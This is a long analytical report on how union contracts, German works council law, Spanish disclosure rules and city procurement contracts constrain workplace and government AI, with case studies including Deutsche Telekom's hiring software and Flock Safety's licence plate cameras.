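These accounts are good evidence that AI changed people's work and that managers pressed staff to use it, but weaker evidence of the alleged breach. Whether there was a breach depends on what Yale had to do before introducing Clarity and whether it did so. A duty to consult staff about any new technology would be much easier to enforce than a general commitment to involve them. The union also chose the accounts, and it ran the survey to prepare for negotiations over its 2027 contract.

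According to the union, Yale says that AI use is not mandatory, though the fundraising worker contradicts this. Even if it is true, it answers only the complaint about pressure, not the complaint that Yale failed to involve staff. Yale could have let every employee ignore Clarity and still have broken a duty to consult them about it.

No grievance over the alleged breach is publicly known, so no arbitrator has ruled on either side's position. The unions are instead seeking new terms. Glesby (2026), in *Yale labor unions push for AI protections*, reported in late October that the university's approach to AI had alarmed the unions about the future of human labour there. New terms could protect staff in future but would not remedy a rollout that has already happened.

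### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Local 34-UNITE HERE fears what it calls "passive automation" at Yale, in which an employer gives more administrative work to AI and does not replace people who resign or retire. The union does not expect AI to cause a sudden wave of dismissals, but it says its membership has begun to shrink fast in the past year.

A ban on layoffs does not stop an employer from cutting jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. Suppose an office has 100 clerks and 8% of them leave each year. If the employer replaces none of them, about 72 clerks will remain after four years. According to the AFT, the Eastern Illinois memorandum forbids the university from laying anyone off or reducing anyone's appointment level because of generative AI, but the quoted terms do not require the university to fill a post when its holder retires.

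Job losses of this kind are also hard to detect. The Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* is based partly on interviews with four journalism union representatives from the United States, the Philippines and Greece. None reported that AI had replaced a member. But a union would not necessarily describe an unfilled vacancy as a replacement, since the member who held the post left voluntarily. A falling headcount does not prove that AI is responsible either, because a hiring freeze to save money would also reduce Local 34's membership.

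Unions have sought stronger terms. The union at the digital media company Ziff Davis asked for a promise that AI would not cause layoffs or pay cuts or be used to fill vacant positions, according to MediaPost. The tentative 2024 contract prohibited layoffs and base salary cuts resulting from generative AI, Nieman Lab reported. The Canadian Union of Public Employees advises its branches to use clauses against contracting out to stop employers from giving union members' work to AI, according to the Canadian HR Reporter. Such a clause protects the work, so it could still apply after the person who did it has left.

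A minimum staffing level would be easier to enforce, because an arbitrator could count the staff without deciding why a post was empty. Employers would resist it strongly, since they might have to keep hiring even if demand fell. A less demanding alternative is to require the employer to give the union a regular list of vacancies, including why each one is unfilled and which AI tools, if any, now do part of the work. The union could then see that posts were disappearing while it still had time to bargain, though the list alone would not save any jobs.

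The person who would have been hired has no claim under any of these contracts and probably never learns that the job existed. The remaining workers may have to do whatever the software cannot. Each unfilled post also shrinks their union, leaving it with less bargaining power when it next tries to negotiate an AI clause.

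## Germany and the US federal workforce: how law strengthens or cancels workplace agreements

When employers in British Columbia refused to discuss AI terms, unions there had no way to make them agree except by striking. German works councils have more leverage because an employer usually needs their consent before introducing software that can monitor staff, and a board with a neutral chair decides if the two sides cannot agree. Federal employees in the United States have lost leverage since March 2025, as the government has cancelled many of their union contracts.

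### How a works council gets terms on AI

Suppose a German insurer wants software that drafts replies to customers and records how long each clerk takes. The works council represents all the clerks, whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the insurer needs the council's consent to introduce any technical device designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Seibold and Grasy (2022), in *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, explain that the Federal Labour Court applies this to any software that makes monitoring possible, whatever its purpose, and to the whole product even if only one function could be used that way. So the insurer cannot avoid the rule by promising that managers will ignore the timings. Even Südwesttextil, an employers' association, accepts in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that AI systems regularly need works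 council consent in practice.

The clerks' representatives may not understand the software well enough to negotiate over it. Section 80(3) lets a works council bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense if it needs one. Since a 2021 amendment, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, so the insurer can no longer argue that the council could manage without one. The two sides still have to agree on the expert's terms.

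If the employer and the works council cannot agree on the software, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. The board has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its decision takes the place of an agreement. This is the main difference from the US duty to bargain, which lets an employer go ahead once talks reach deadlock. The board can still approve the software over the works council's objections, probably with conditions, so the council's consent right is not an absolute veto.

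The usual result is a works agreement, which binds the employer and applies directly to everyone it covers. If one side ends an agreement on monitoring technology, the terms normally stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. An employer therefore gains little by waiting for the agreement to expire.

None of this helps employees who have not elected a works council, and many workplaces have none. Separate staff representation laws cover public employees. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, notes that the federal staff representation law lacks the AI provisions added to the Works Constitution Act, and that some observers want parliament to add them.

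### Deutsche Telekom's hiring software

Deutsche Telekom had about 4,000 vacancies in 2024. Its recruiters needed six working days to draw up a shortlist and about 40 more to choose someone, and the company feared that good applicants were giving up. It decided to use Eightfold, an AI system that scores how well each person matches a job or project. The group works council negotiated over the system for 20 days, starting in summer 2023, and signed a pilot agreement in early 2024. *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (Bargmann, 2025), written for the trade union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation in Germany, describes the agreement's terms.

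| Subject | Rule in the pilot agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching people to jobs | The AI compares job title, work experience, education and skills |
| Decisions about staff | Only people may make them |
| Age, sex, disability and similar data | The system stores them, but the AI may not use them for matching or forecasts |
| Training the AI | Anonymised data only |
| Preferences for women, disabled people or internal applicants | Recruiters apply them when they make the final choice |
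| Checks | Joint reviews, user surveys and summaries of outside audits |
| Permanent use | Requires an evaluation and further negotiation |

The short list of criteria is probably the strongest term. It bars the model from starting to use someone's health or age, even if the model keeps learning. Works councils' established tools for software include agreed data catalogues and bans on anything not expressly permitted, according to Grasy's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide for the union IG Metall. Grasy warns that these tools need further development for AI, because people can find it hard or impossible to follow how a trained system reaches a result.

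Two problems weaken the rule that people decide. First, the software may score some candidates too low for a recruiter ever to consider them. For example, a Telekom technician who has taught herself data analysis but has never held a job in it might be ruled out this way, even though a recruiter could see her potential at an interview. Bargmann regards this as a basic problem with matching by formal criteria. Second, recruiters may accept the AI's suggestions unchecked because they have to work in the old and new systems at once while Telekom expects the same efficiency, according to Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the works council's IT committee.

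The agreement also allows more monitoring than one of its clauses implies. That clause says Eightfold is not meant for checking individual performance or behaviour, but it exempts the skills analysis and forecasts that the company bought the system for. Managers can see estimates of how likely each team member is to leave and how much the loss would matter.

Access to the system was one of two main points of conflict in the talks. The works council wanted its own log-in to inspect Eightfold directly. Telekom objected that works councils hardly use such access where they have it, and Bargmann concedes that many members lack the technical skills. The council now lists independent access and reports of aggregated data among its tools. It also regularly receives a summary of the bias audits that outside firms carry out for Eightfold.

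Bargmann does not describe a duty to log each recommendation and whether the recruiter followed it. Without that record, the council would struggle to find out whether people are really making the decisions. Suriano also wants a report on how often employees express interest in a project and are passed over, and he plans to raise it at the next review.

Telekom must evaluate the system and negotiate again before making it permanent. In principle, the works council could then demand its removal. Bargmann doubts that a conciliation board would order a company to scrap such a large system, so the council can more realistically use the renegotiation to win better terms.

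IBM's works council in Germany negotiated rules for AI in general after the company proposed software that would suggest pay rises. The works council assigns each system to one of five risk classes, based on the employer's answers to a fixed list of questions. In slides from IBM (2023), the works council puts book recommendations near the bottom and salary recommendations in the middle or upper classes. The rules ban the top class, which includes systems that make decisions about individual employees. IBM resisted that ban for a long time, according to Seibold and Grasy.

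If IBM and its German works council disagree about whether a product is AI, the council's view prevails, according to its chair. Politico's journalists had to go to arbitration partly because their contract did not settle a similar question. By late 2022, IBM had introduced only low-risk systems in Germany, so the ban had not yet been tested.

### The Hamburg ChatGPT decision

In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop the use of ChatGPT at a global medical technology manufacturer. The company had published intranet guidelines allowing employees to use generative AI at work. Use was voluntary, and employees had to use private accounts at their own expense, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The works council argued that the company had grossly violated its rights, and sought a temporary injunction against both the use of the tools and the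 publication of the guidelines.

The court found no violation. As the law firm Bird & Bird explains, employees used ChatGPT by choice and only through a web browser, so the judges saw no risk of surveillance. The employer did not run the accounts, so it had no usage records it could use to monitor anyone.

This reasoning leaves most workplace AI within the consent right. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) limits the decision to employers that provide no AI infrastructure of their own. If the manufacturer had bought company accounts that let managers see who used ChatGPT and how often, the works council would have had a much stronger case. But the decision gives employers an incentive to avoid negotiating by leaving staff to use private accounts, even though this gives the company less control over confidential information.

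The Hamburg court is a court of first instance and was ruling on an urgent application, so other courts need not follow its decision. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the highest courts have not ruled on many questions about the reach of section 87(1) no. 6.

Employers also have ways to weaken the consent right without going to court. People interviewed for *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), a study of German companies, said firms may play down the AI in a personnel tool to avoid scrutiny. Some functions had been moved beyond the reach of local works councils. Bargmann warns that international companies can test a system abroad and then roll it out worldwide, by which time it is too late or no longer technically feasible to make special rules for Germany. Suriano has heard Telekom call a request technically impossible when the feature was part of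 a different licence.

### Spain: a right to know how the algorithm works

Spanish law gives workers' representatives a right to information but not a right of consent. Marciniak describes the 2021 Riders Law, which entitles them to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that influence working conditions and employment. The law is named after food delivery couriers, but the duty to disclose this information applies to employers in general.

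Suppose a courier's app offers her fewer shifts each week. Her representatives can ask whether the app counts the orders she has turned down and, if so, propose a contract term forbidding that. The Hollywood writers' guild, by contrast, relies heavily on its members to notice AI use before it knows what to ask.

The delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with Spain's two largest union confederations, CCOO and UGT, in December 2021. The agreement set up a joint committee on algorithms, where the unions can regularly use the information the law entitles them to. But the law does not require a company to change a rule after disclosing it. General information about the rules also does not show whether the app applied them correctly to a particular courier. Her representatives would need records of the app's decisions to check that.

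### How the US government cancelled its own contracts

President Trump's Executive Order 14,251, issued in March 2025, removed a wide range of federal agencies from the law that gives their employees union rights. The stated reason was national security, according to HRD's *Appeals court lets Trump strip collective bargaining from security agencies*. Columbia Gorge News reported that six unions that sued represent about 800,000 civilian employees.

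Agencies then began to cancel contracts. In August 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency canceled contracts covering thousands of employees, although national security is only part of its work. The Economic Policy Institute notes that government lawyers had told judges agencies would not cancel contracts until the litigation ended.

Unions have repeatedly won court orders and then lost them. In April 2025, a judge in Washington stopped the government from applying Trump's collective bargaining ban to the National Treasury Employees Union, but an appeals court lifted his injunction three weeks later (Zheliabovskii, *Judge Blocks Trump's Federal Collective Bargaining Ban*, 2025). That September, the same judge told the government to recognise some other unions' contracts while their case continued (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Shields Federal Union Rights as Agencies Cancel Pacts*, 2025).

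The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a different injunction in February 2026. It held that the unions had not shown they were likely to prove that Trump was retaliating against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Voids Order Restoring Federal Union Contracts* (2026). HRD reports that the court ruled for the administration again on 17 June. The panel did not decide whether the executive order was lawful.

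In August 2026, a judge enforced an earlier injunction against the Department of Veterans Affairs just before its contract with the American Federation of Government Employees was due to end. *Judge rejects VA's third attempt to cancel union contracts* (Wagner, 2026) describes this as the department's third attempt to cancel. By October, an appeals panel had found that the judge had gone too far in examining whether the department was complying with particular contract terms (Wagner, 2026, *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA's contested union contract expiration*). In November, the judge said the department was "subverting" her order, but that she could not change it during the appeal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: VA is "subverting" court order in union case*).

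The Bureau of Prisons responded to an injunction by cancelling its union contracts again. Its lawyers argued that the injunction did not prevent a second cancellation (Wagner 2026, *Bureau of Prisons re-terminates union contracts despite court order*). By 30 November the bureau was appealing the rulings that had blocked its cancellations (Wagner 2026, *Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts*).

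In December 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to reverse the executive order, but the Bureau of Prisons was still cancelling contracts ten months later.

The executive order targeted entire union agreements, regardless of what they said about technology, so the cancellations do not show that agencies wanted to escape limits on AI or that such limits had worked badly. But an AI clause lasts only as long as the contract that contains it. Suppose a benefits office had promised to give 60 days' notice before using software to score its claims staff. Once the office cancelled the contract, it could start scoring them the next day, and the union could no longer file a grievance. A court might restore the contract a year later, but managers could already have used the scores to decide promotions.

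Federal unions also have few other places to take complaints. The Treasury employees' union argues that it cannot get redress from the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which normally handles federal labour disputes, and cites a recent decision by the authority as evidence (Wagner, 2026, *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts' court on Trump's union EOs*).

Private employers cannot use this executive order to cancel their contracts. German works councils are also safer from sudden change because an act of parliament sets out their rights, although a later parliament could narrow those rights.

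### Proposals to change US law

The Economic Policy Institute argued in November 2026 that workers need more power to counter employers' use of AI. It published proposals with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US union federation, and two other groups. They want Congress to strengthen collective bargaining through legislation such as the PRO Act, a broad labour bill that would make it easier to form unions and would penalise employers that violate workers' rights.

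For AI, the bill's most useful provision may be its procedure for first contracts. If a new union and an employer could not agree, a mediator would try to help them, and arbitrators could then impose a contract. A new call-centre union could ask the arbitrators to require notice of AI monitoring, much as a German works council can go to a conciliation board. But the arbitrators might refuse, as the Ontario hospital board did when OPSEU asked for notice.

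The procedure would not help a union renewing an existing contract, and the bill would not restore federal employees' rights because a different statute covers them. Making it easier to organise would not by itself settle whether an employer must bargain over a decision to replace people with AI, a question the Supreme Court left open in 1981. Congress could settle it by listing the introduction of AI as a mandatory subject of bargaining. Employers could still go ahead with AI if bargaining deadlocked, unless Congress also created something like the German board.

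Business groups oppose the PRO Act, partly because arbitrators who do not have to run the company could set its costs and working rules. Employers also argue that bargaining over technology would slow them down and reveal their plans to competitors. The Supreme Court recognised in *First National Maintenance* that managers may need speed, flexibility and secrecy.

The German experience partly supports the objection about delay. Telekom needed about half a year to reach a pilot agreement on one system, and a smaller company might find 20 days of negotiation a heavy burden. However, Telekom could use Eightfold during the pilot before settling the terms for permanent use. A US law could similarly allow a limited trial while bargaining continued, if the employer could not use the results to discipline or dismiss anyone.

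## Cities and states: terms in contracts to buy AI

When an American city buys AI, its purchasing, legal and IT staff negotiate the contract. The residents on whom the city will use the system take no part, unlike German employees, whose works councils negotiate for them over workplace software. Many purchases involve no negotiation. Even when a city wins good terms, its officials still have to notice a breach and be willing to act on it. Since 2025, disputes over Flock Safety's licence plate cameras have tested whether cities do both.

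### How a purchase becomes a contract

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. The researchers found participants through professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities, so a small town with one IT manager may work very differently.

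Suppose a city's housing department wants the rent software described earlier, which flags missed payments and recommends evictions. In a full purchase, the department publishes a request for proposals that sets out what it needs, sellers submit detailed proposals, and staff score them. In one of the cities, ten employees gave each proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan, then met to pick three finalists for a live demonstration. The city then chooses a winner, and the two sides agree on a contract. Some city councils must approve every contract, which gives residents a chance to object in public, but other councils don't have to vote.

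The department could ask about AI at each of these stages. It could use its request to require sellers to report error rates, its scorecard to award points for good answers, and the contract to make those answers binding. It probably has the most leverage before it picks a winner, while sellers are still competing.

Cities and sellers usually each start from their own standard agreement. All seven cities had one for IT purchases, covering matters such as data security and the city's ownership of its data. A busy official can easily miss terms in the seller's agreement. One city that was struggling to reach a seller discovered that its contract entitled it to five phone calls of support.

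Cities found it harder to write good terms because sellers kept systems behind a paywall until a contract was signed. Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted a contract only after the AI had caused harm. Sellers also refused requests for basic information, often claiming it was intellectual property. They would not give accuracy figures by demographic group or say whether they would train their models on city data.

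When a seller withheld information or failed a city's standards, whether the city still bought the product depended largely on who could stop the purchase. One IT director, whose city required an AI review before any purchase, turned down a product after the seller told her that its model's performance was "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though the seller had failed the city's standards.

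### Purchases that skip the negotiation

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches city governments without a formal competition. This is a judgement from interviews, not a count, but the employees described several common routes:

- Staff can buy cheap tools with a city payment card. Below a price threshold, which varies by city, they may not have to tell anyone.
- Many tools are free, at least at first. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker.
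- Companies and foundations donate software. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing system as a gift.
- A city can adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without reopening the terms.
- Sellers add AI features to software the city already uses. Some cities could not switch these features off, and one stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker.

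On the first two routes, the city accepts the seller's terms of use as written. The price thresholds reserve scrutiny for the riskiest purchases, on the assumption that these cost the most. That assumption is less reliable for AI than for school buses, because a caseworker who asks a free chatbot whether a tenant's excuse is believable could do more harm than a million-dollar payroll system.

Some cities have partly closed the gap. One sends every deal with a company, including donations, through a central review. Three had set up a separate AI review that can cover free and cheap tools, but staff still have to report what they want to use.

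Shared contracts matter more for states. One state negotiates the contract and others then adopt it, as Kim and Kesari (2026) explain in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists. In a dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts, over four in five came through one shared programme, NASPO ValuePoint. If the lead state does not ask for an audit right, dozens of governments may go without one, though a good clause would spread in the same way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group that campaigns against police surveillance, argues that surveillance companies use these agreements to avoid competitive bidding. It also argues that contracts get little attention when they appear on consent agendas, the lists of routine items that a council approves together.

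### What a model audit term would contain

The best-known American template comes from the GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023 and which now has more than 3,000 members in 900 government agencies. Its Vendor Agreement is an addendum that a city can attach to an ordinary contract. According to Johnson and colleagues, its terms require a seller to prepare a plan for AI incidents, repair any damage they cause, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. Most cities in their study planned to pick out the parts they considered most important. The European Union also has model clauses, with versions for different levels of risk.

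Kim and Kesari would add performance targets that a seller must meet before the government renews the contract. They would also add a fact sheet that the seller updates whenever it retrains the model or the government uses the model for something new. The table applies these ideas to the rent software. Its wording is illustrative and not quoted from any template.

| Subject | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
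| Audit access | The city, or an auditor it chooses, may inspect the system's logs and test it on past cases twice a year. The seller may not refuse by claiming a trade secret. |
| Performance reporting | Each quarter the seller will report how many eviction recommendations caseworkers rejected, in total and by tenants' race, sex and age. |
| Notice of changes | The seller will give 30 days' written notice before it retrains the model, adds a feature or changes who can see the data. It will wait for the city's written approval. |
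| Logs | The seller will record every search and every change of settings, with the name of the person responsible, and keep the records for five years. |
| Termination | The city may suspend use immediately after a breach and leave without penalty if the seller has not fixed it in 30 days. The seller will then return and delete the city's data and remove its equipment within 30 days. |

Each term would be weak alone. A seller has little reason to report poor results, so the city needs audit access to check the quarterly figures. An audit in March doesn't cover a model the seller retrained in April, so the city also needs notice of changes. A city that finds a serious fault may still keep using the system if it owes five more years of fees.

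Someone also has to do the auditing. One city that used AI to detect gunshots got no performance results from the seller and no advice on how to measure performance, so its staff created their own measures. Perhaps few cities have people who can do that. Several employees thought monitoring was the seller's job, and a privacy specialist said her department asked sellers for accuracy statistics without knowing what counted as a good result.

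Even with the full set of terms, a tenant would depend on the housing department unless the contract let her enforce the terms or required the city to publish the audits.

### How often state contracts include such terms

Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, meaning standard clauses like those covering events outside anyone's control. The averages below are calculated from their totals.

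| Kind of provision | Share | Approximate number | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 77% | 2,904 | 13.5 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 113 | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 91 | 0.4 |

The averages per contract are more informative than the shares. A contract can contain an excellent audit clause among 40 pages of boilerplate, and a low share would then reflect the lawyers' thoroughness more than the city's level of protection. There are only about 91 fairness and accountability provisions across 215 contracts, so at least 124 contracts must have none. The real number is probably higher, since some contracts are likely to have two or more. Transparency terms could in principle appear in nearly every contract or be concentrated in a few.

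These figures come from research that is still under way. The three states may not be typical, and Utah led the negotiation of many shared contracts, so its wording may have an outsized influence. The 215 contracts are only about a fifth of the more than 1,000 the researchers identified in those states. Above all, counting provisions does not measure how strong they are. A duty to send an annual report and a right to test the system at any time would each count as one transparency provision.

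In 2013 Michigan signed a $47 million contract for an unemployment insurance system that used algorithms to detect fraud. Over the next two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari report that the contract had no meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits, which could have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate. That is plausible, though officials would have had to use any audit right and believe the results. The people accused obtained a $20 million settlement through a class action, not through the contract. The contract for the replacement system, projected to cost $78 million over ten years, also lacks such terms.

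### Licence plate cameras and the rules on sharing

Flock Safety leases cameras to police departments and other customers. The cameras photograph every passing car, and AI reads the plate and turns details such as colour and bumper stickers into searchable data, according to the Institute for Justice's *San Jose License Plate Readers*, a page about the group's lawsuit against that city. Police can search their own records and, if the settings allow it, those of other departments. Access to other departments' records is much of the product's appeal, because a stolen car may soon leave the area.

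Some states limit how police share license-plate data. California forbids police to share it with federal or out-of-state agencies. A 2023 Illinois law forbids sharing it to enforce immigration or abortion laws, according to Illinois Public Media's *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*. Cities can be stricter, as Mountain View, California, was when it required even other police forces in the state to get its permission and sign an agreement before searching its data.

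Whether a department followed these rules depended on settings in Flock's software. A "national lookup" feature let agencies across the country search one another's records, and a "statewide lookup" did the same within California. If the wrong setting was on, a department could break the law without anyone there knowing.

### Illinois and Evanston

The Illinois audit began after reports that out-of-state police had used Flock to look for a woman who had recently had an abortion. In June 2025, according to the local television station WAND, the office of Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that it would examine data sharing by a sample of 12 local police agencies. In August, Giannoulias said the audit had found US Customs and Border Protection searching Illinois cameras, in violation of state law. He ordered Flock to cut off the agency's access, according to Citizen Newspaper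 Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*.

Flock described the access as part of a small trial. The company had already paused its pilot programmes with Customs and Border Protection and another federal agency, citing confusion and concern about the purpose of their investigations, according to an Associated Press report that Miller reproduced in *Giannoulias* (2025). In ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out* (2025), Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, said that the agencies had to declare that they would not use the data for forbidden purposes, and that the company had fixed the problem. A declaration is a weak safeguard for an agency whose main work includes immigration enforcement, and Flock could have blocked the searches in its software.

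On 26 August 2025, the day after Giannoulias's announcement, the Chicago suburb of Evanston switched off all 19 of its Flock cameras and gave the company notice that the contract would end a month later. *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (City of Evanston, 2025) cites the audit and what it calls Flock's admission that it had not set up separate permissions for federal users. Evanston's police kept their access to other agencies' data during that last month, although the city's own cameras were no longer supplying the network.

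A Flock representative told the Illinois Times (2025) that the company was contesting the cancellation as a violation of the contract. Stop Flock's *City of Evanston*, an entry in a campaign group's directory, quotes the city as maintaining that the breach was "material, intentional, and cannot be cured". The city probably used the words "cannot be cured" to rule out the usual period for fixing a breach, since Flock could change its settings for future searches but could not undo those that border agents had already made.

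Flock then reinstalled the cameras Evanston had ordered it to take down, and the city covered them with plastic sheeting, according to a summary of the Chicago Tribune's *After Evanston fires Flock, it reinstalls license-plate reader, so Evanston covers them*. The sheeting let Evanston stop the surveillance without waiting for the contract dispute to be resolved.

Other cities have had similar trouble. Dayton, Ohio, also bagged its cameras, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*. 404 Media's *Flock Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment*, drawing on emails obtained through a records request, reported that Flock told city staff in Verona, Wisconsin, not to remove three cameras that the council had voted to stop using, and that a Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely. In October 2026, cameras reappeared in Dayton, Minnesota,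 which had rejected them, according to TechSpot's *Flock can't seem to take no for an answer* (2026). That same month, Feder's *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (2026) reported that the police chief in nearby Plymouth had unplugged the cameras because Flock would not say when it would collect them. These cases show why a removal deadline, like the one in the illustrative termination clause, matters.

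### Mountain View

Mountain View approved its Flock contract in May 2024, and the first camera went live on 14 August. For about three months, agencies across the country could search that camera's data. Those that did included offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and an air force base in Virginia, according to City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). A statewide search setting was on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras until police noticed and disabled it on 5 January 2026, almost 17 months after the first camera went live.

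Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) counted more than 250 agencies that had searched the city's data without its approval. They made roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025. One search can run through hundreds of departments' records at once, so this total is not the number of Mountain View drivers police looked up. The released logs do not show what the searches were for.

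The city and the company disagree about who was responsible. In its statement, Mountain View blames Flock for turning on the national setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. A Flock spokeswoman said that such settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). The city also said, according to the same report, that Flock could not work out how the setting was turned on or off. Flock had also not kept the records that would show whether the federal searches found anything. The logging term in the table above would have settled both points.

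The police department was partly responsible too. It audited the system regularly but mostly checked searches by its own officers, so it missed searches by everyone else. Its chief, Mike Canfield, said Flock had not performed as "required by our contract", but he did not cite a clause. The strict approval rule was in the city's policy. If the contract did not repeat it, Flock could argue that it had broken no promise to the city, whatever state law required.

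Canfield shut down all the cameras on 2 February, and on 24 February the council voted unanimously to end the contract, just seven weeks after police turned off the statewide setting. The Politico dispute took far longer, but a city does not need an arbitrator's permission to stop using a product. The Mountain View Voice (2026) reported that Mountain View had paid Flock $154,650 by the time of the vote and that one council member mentioned efforts to get money back.

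Flock said it had since changed its platform to block out-of-state searches in California and hoped to work with the city again. It also pointed to burglaries and a reported kidnapping that the cameras had helped police investigate. Canfield agreed the cameras were valuable, and before the vote the city was looking at other suppliers, but several council members did not want plate readers from any company.

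### Search logs as an audit tool

Flock's software logs who made each search and the reason given, and these logs have exposed much of the outside access. In a July 2025 audit, Berkeley's police found that some searches of their data contained the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). Records requested by a resident of Pflugerville, a Texas town of about 68,000 people, showed that 459 outside agencies had searched the town's data 1.6 million times in six months, compared with 5,078 searches by its own police (Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*). Several leaders in Palo Alto had said publicly that, as far as they knew, out-of-state agencies could not see the city's data, but records requested by a local newspaper showed otherwise, San José Spotlight (2026) reported.

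Hollywood's writers have no comparable record of how studios use AI. Even so, a log can mislead the people who rely on it.

An officer can type almost anything as the reason for a search. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, from the activist site HaveIBeenFlocked, points to hundreds of thousands of entries that contain only words such as "inv" or "test". It estimates that a town reviewing the nationwide log would have to check around 150,000 searches every week. Keyword checks make this review manageable, but they catch only officers who enter their real reason. Tiburon, a town near San Francisco, searched its logs for the names of federal agencies and flagged 22 police departments. A local newspaper that checked the same logs could not confirm five of them, according to Local News Matters.

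A log also doesn't record what happens to a search result afterwards. An approved department can run a search on a federal agent's behalf and pass on the result, a practice that privacy lawyers call side-door sharing. Mountain View had approved the police in El Cajon, California, who searched its data about 7,000 times in a year. California's attorney general was already suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. Mountain View cut off El Cajon's access only after the Mountain View Voice asked about it.

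Publishing the logs also creates a privacy problem. Several police departments released them without removing licence plates, which exposed the targets of active investigations. A website then made more than 2.3 million plates searchable. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that Flock responded by threatening the site and sharply reducing what its audit logs contain. The privacy concern was legitimate, because a stalker or a suspect could read the police's searches, but Flock was able to cut back the logs for everyone even though they are meant to check its own system.

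A contract could handle this better by specifying what the log must record and letting an independent auditor see the whole log, as the Hollywood writers' agreement does with streaming figures. The auditor would publish how many searches each agency ran and how many broke the rules, without naming anyone.

Flock's standard terms have become more favorable to the company. They now give it a perpetual right to use customers' data to "support and improve" its services, even after a customer has left, according to Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the cameras. Stanley says the new terms also strengthen Flock's position on liability, termination and arbitration. A large customer can resist such terms more easily than a town with 19 cameras. In July 2026 the Los Angeles Police Department said it would not renew its contract because of terms on who owns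 the data, and in September the two sides were still negotiating, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

### What residents could do themselves

Records requests have worked best for finding breaches. They need no lawyer and no permission from the city's purchasing staff, but they can be slow. The Mountain View Voice submitted its request in July 2025, and the police disclosed the outside access in late January 2026 but blacked out the reason for each search. The city credits its own audit with the discovery, while the newspaper reports that its request partly prompted that audit. It may never be clear whether the police would have looked so closely without the request.

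Residents can also press their city council to end a contract. Dozens spoke against the cameras before Mountain View's vote. Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counts more than 200 cities and counties that have ended Flock contracts since 2021, including more than 90 in August 2026. Flock says it gains about ten new customers for each one that does not renew. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reported both claims. Both can be true, so a driver whose city has cancelled may still pass Flock cameras in the next city, where she has no vote.

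The Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026) presents Dunwoody, Georgia, as a city that believes it can manage the risks without ending its contract, through negotiation, oversight and transparency. Dunwoody's mayor advises others to begin with a needs assessment that involves both police and civilian leaders. Los Angeles now requires public input and a police commission vote before the city signs any new contract for license plate readers, which gives residents a say while the terms are still open.

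Suing on the city's contract is the least promising route, since a driver would probably count as only an incidental beneficiary. *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026) reports that five drivers filed a class action against Flock in California on 25 November 2026. Their seven claims are based on privacy, negligence and unfair competition law, and none is for breach of contract. The drivers are seeking at least $2,500 for each violation.

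Flock says it shut off national lookup for California agencies in 2025. The drivers allege that data kept leaving the state by other means. They cite a search that the California Highway Patrol ran for federal immigration officers in April 2025, which reached the records of 845 agencies. They also allege that Flock gave the US Border Patrol an account that May, after telling police customers it had no federal contracts. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

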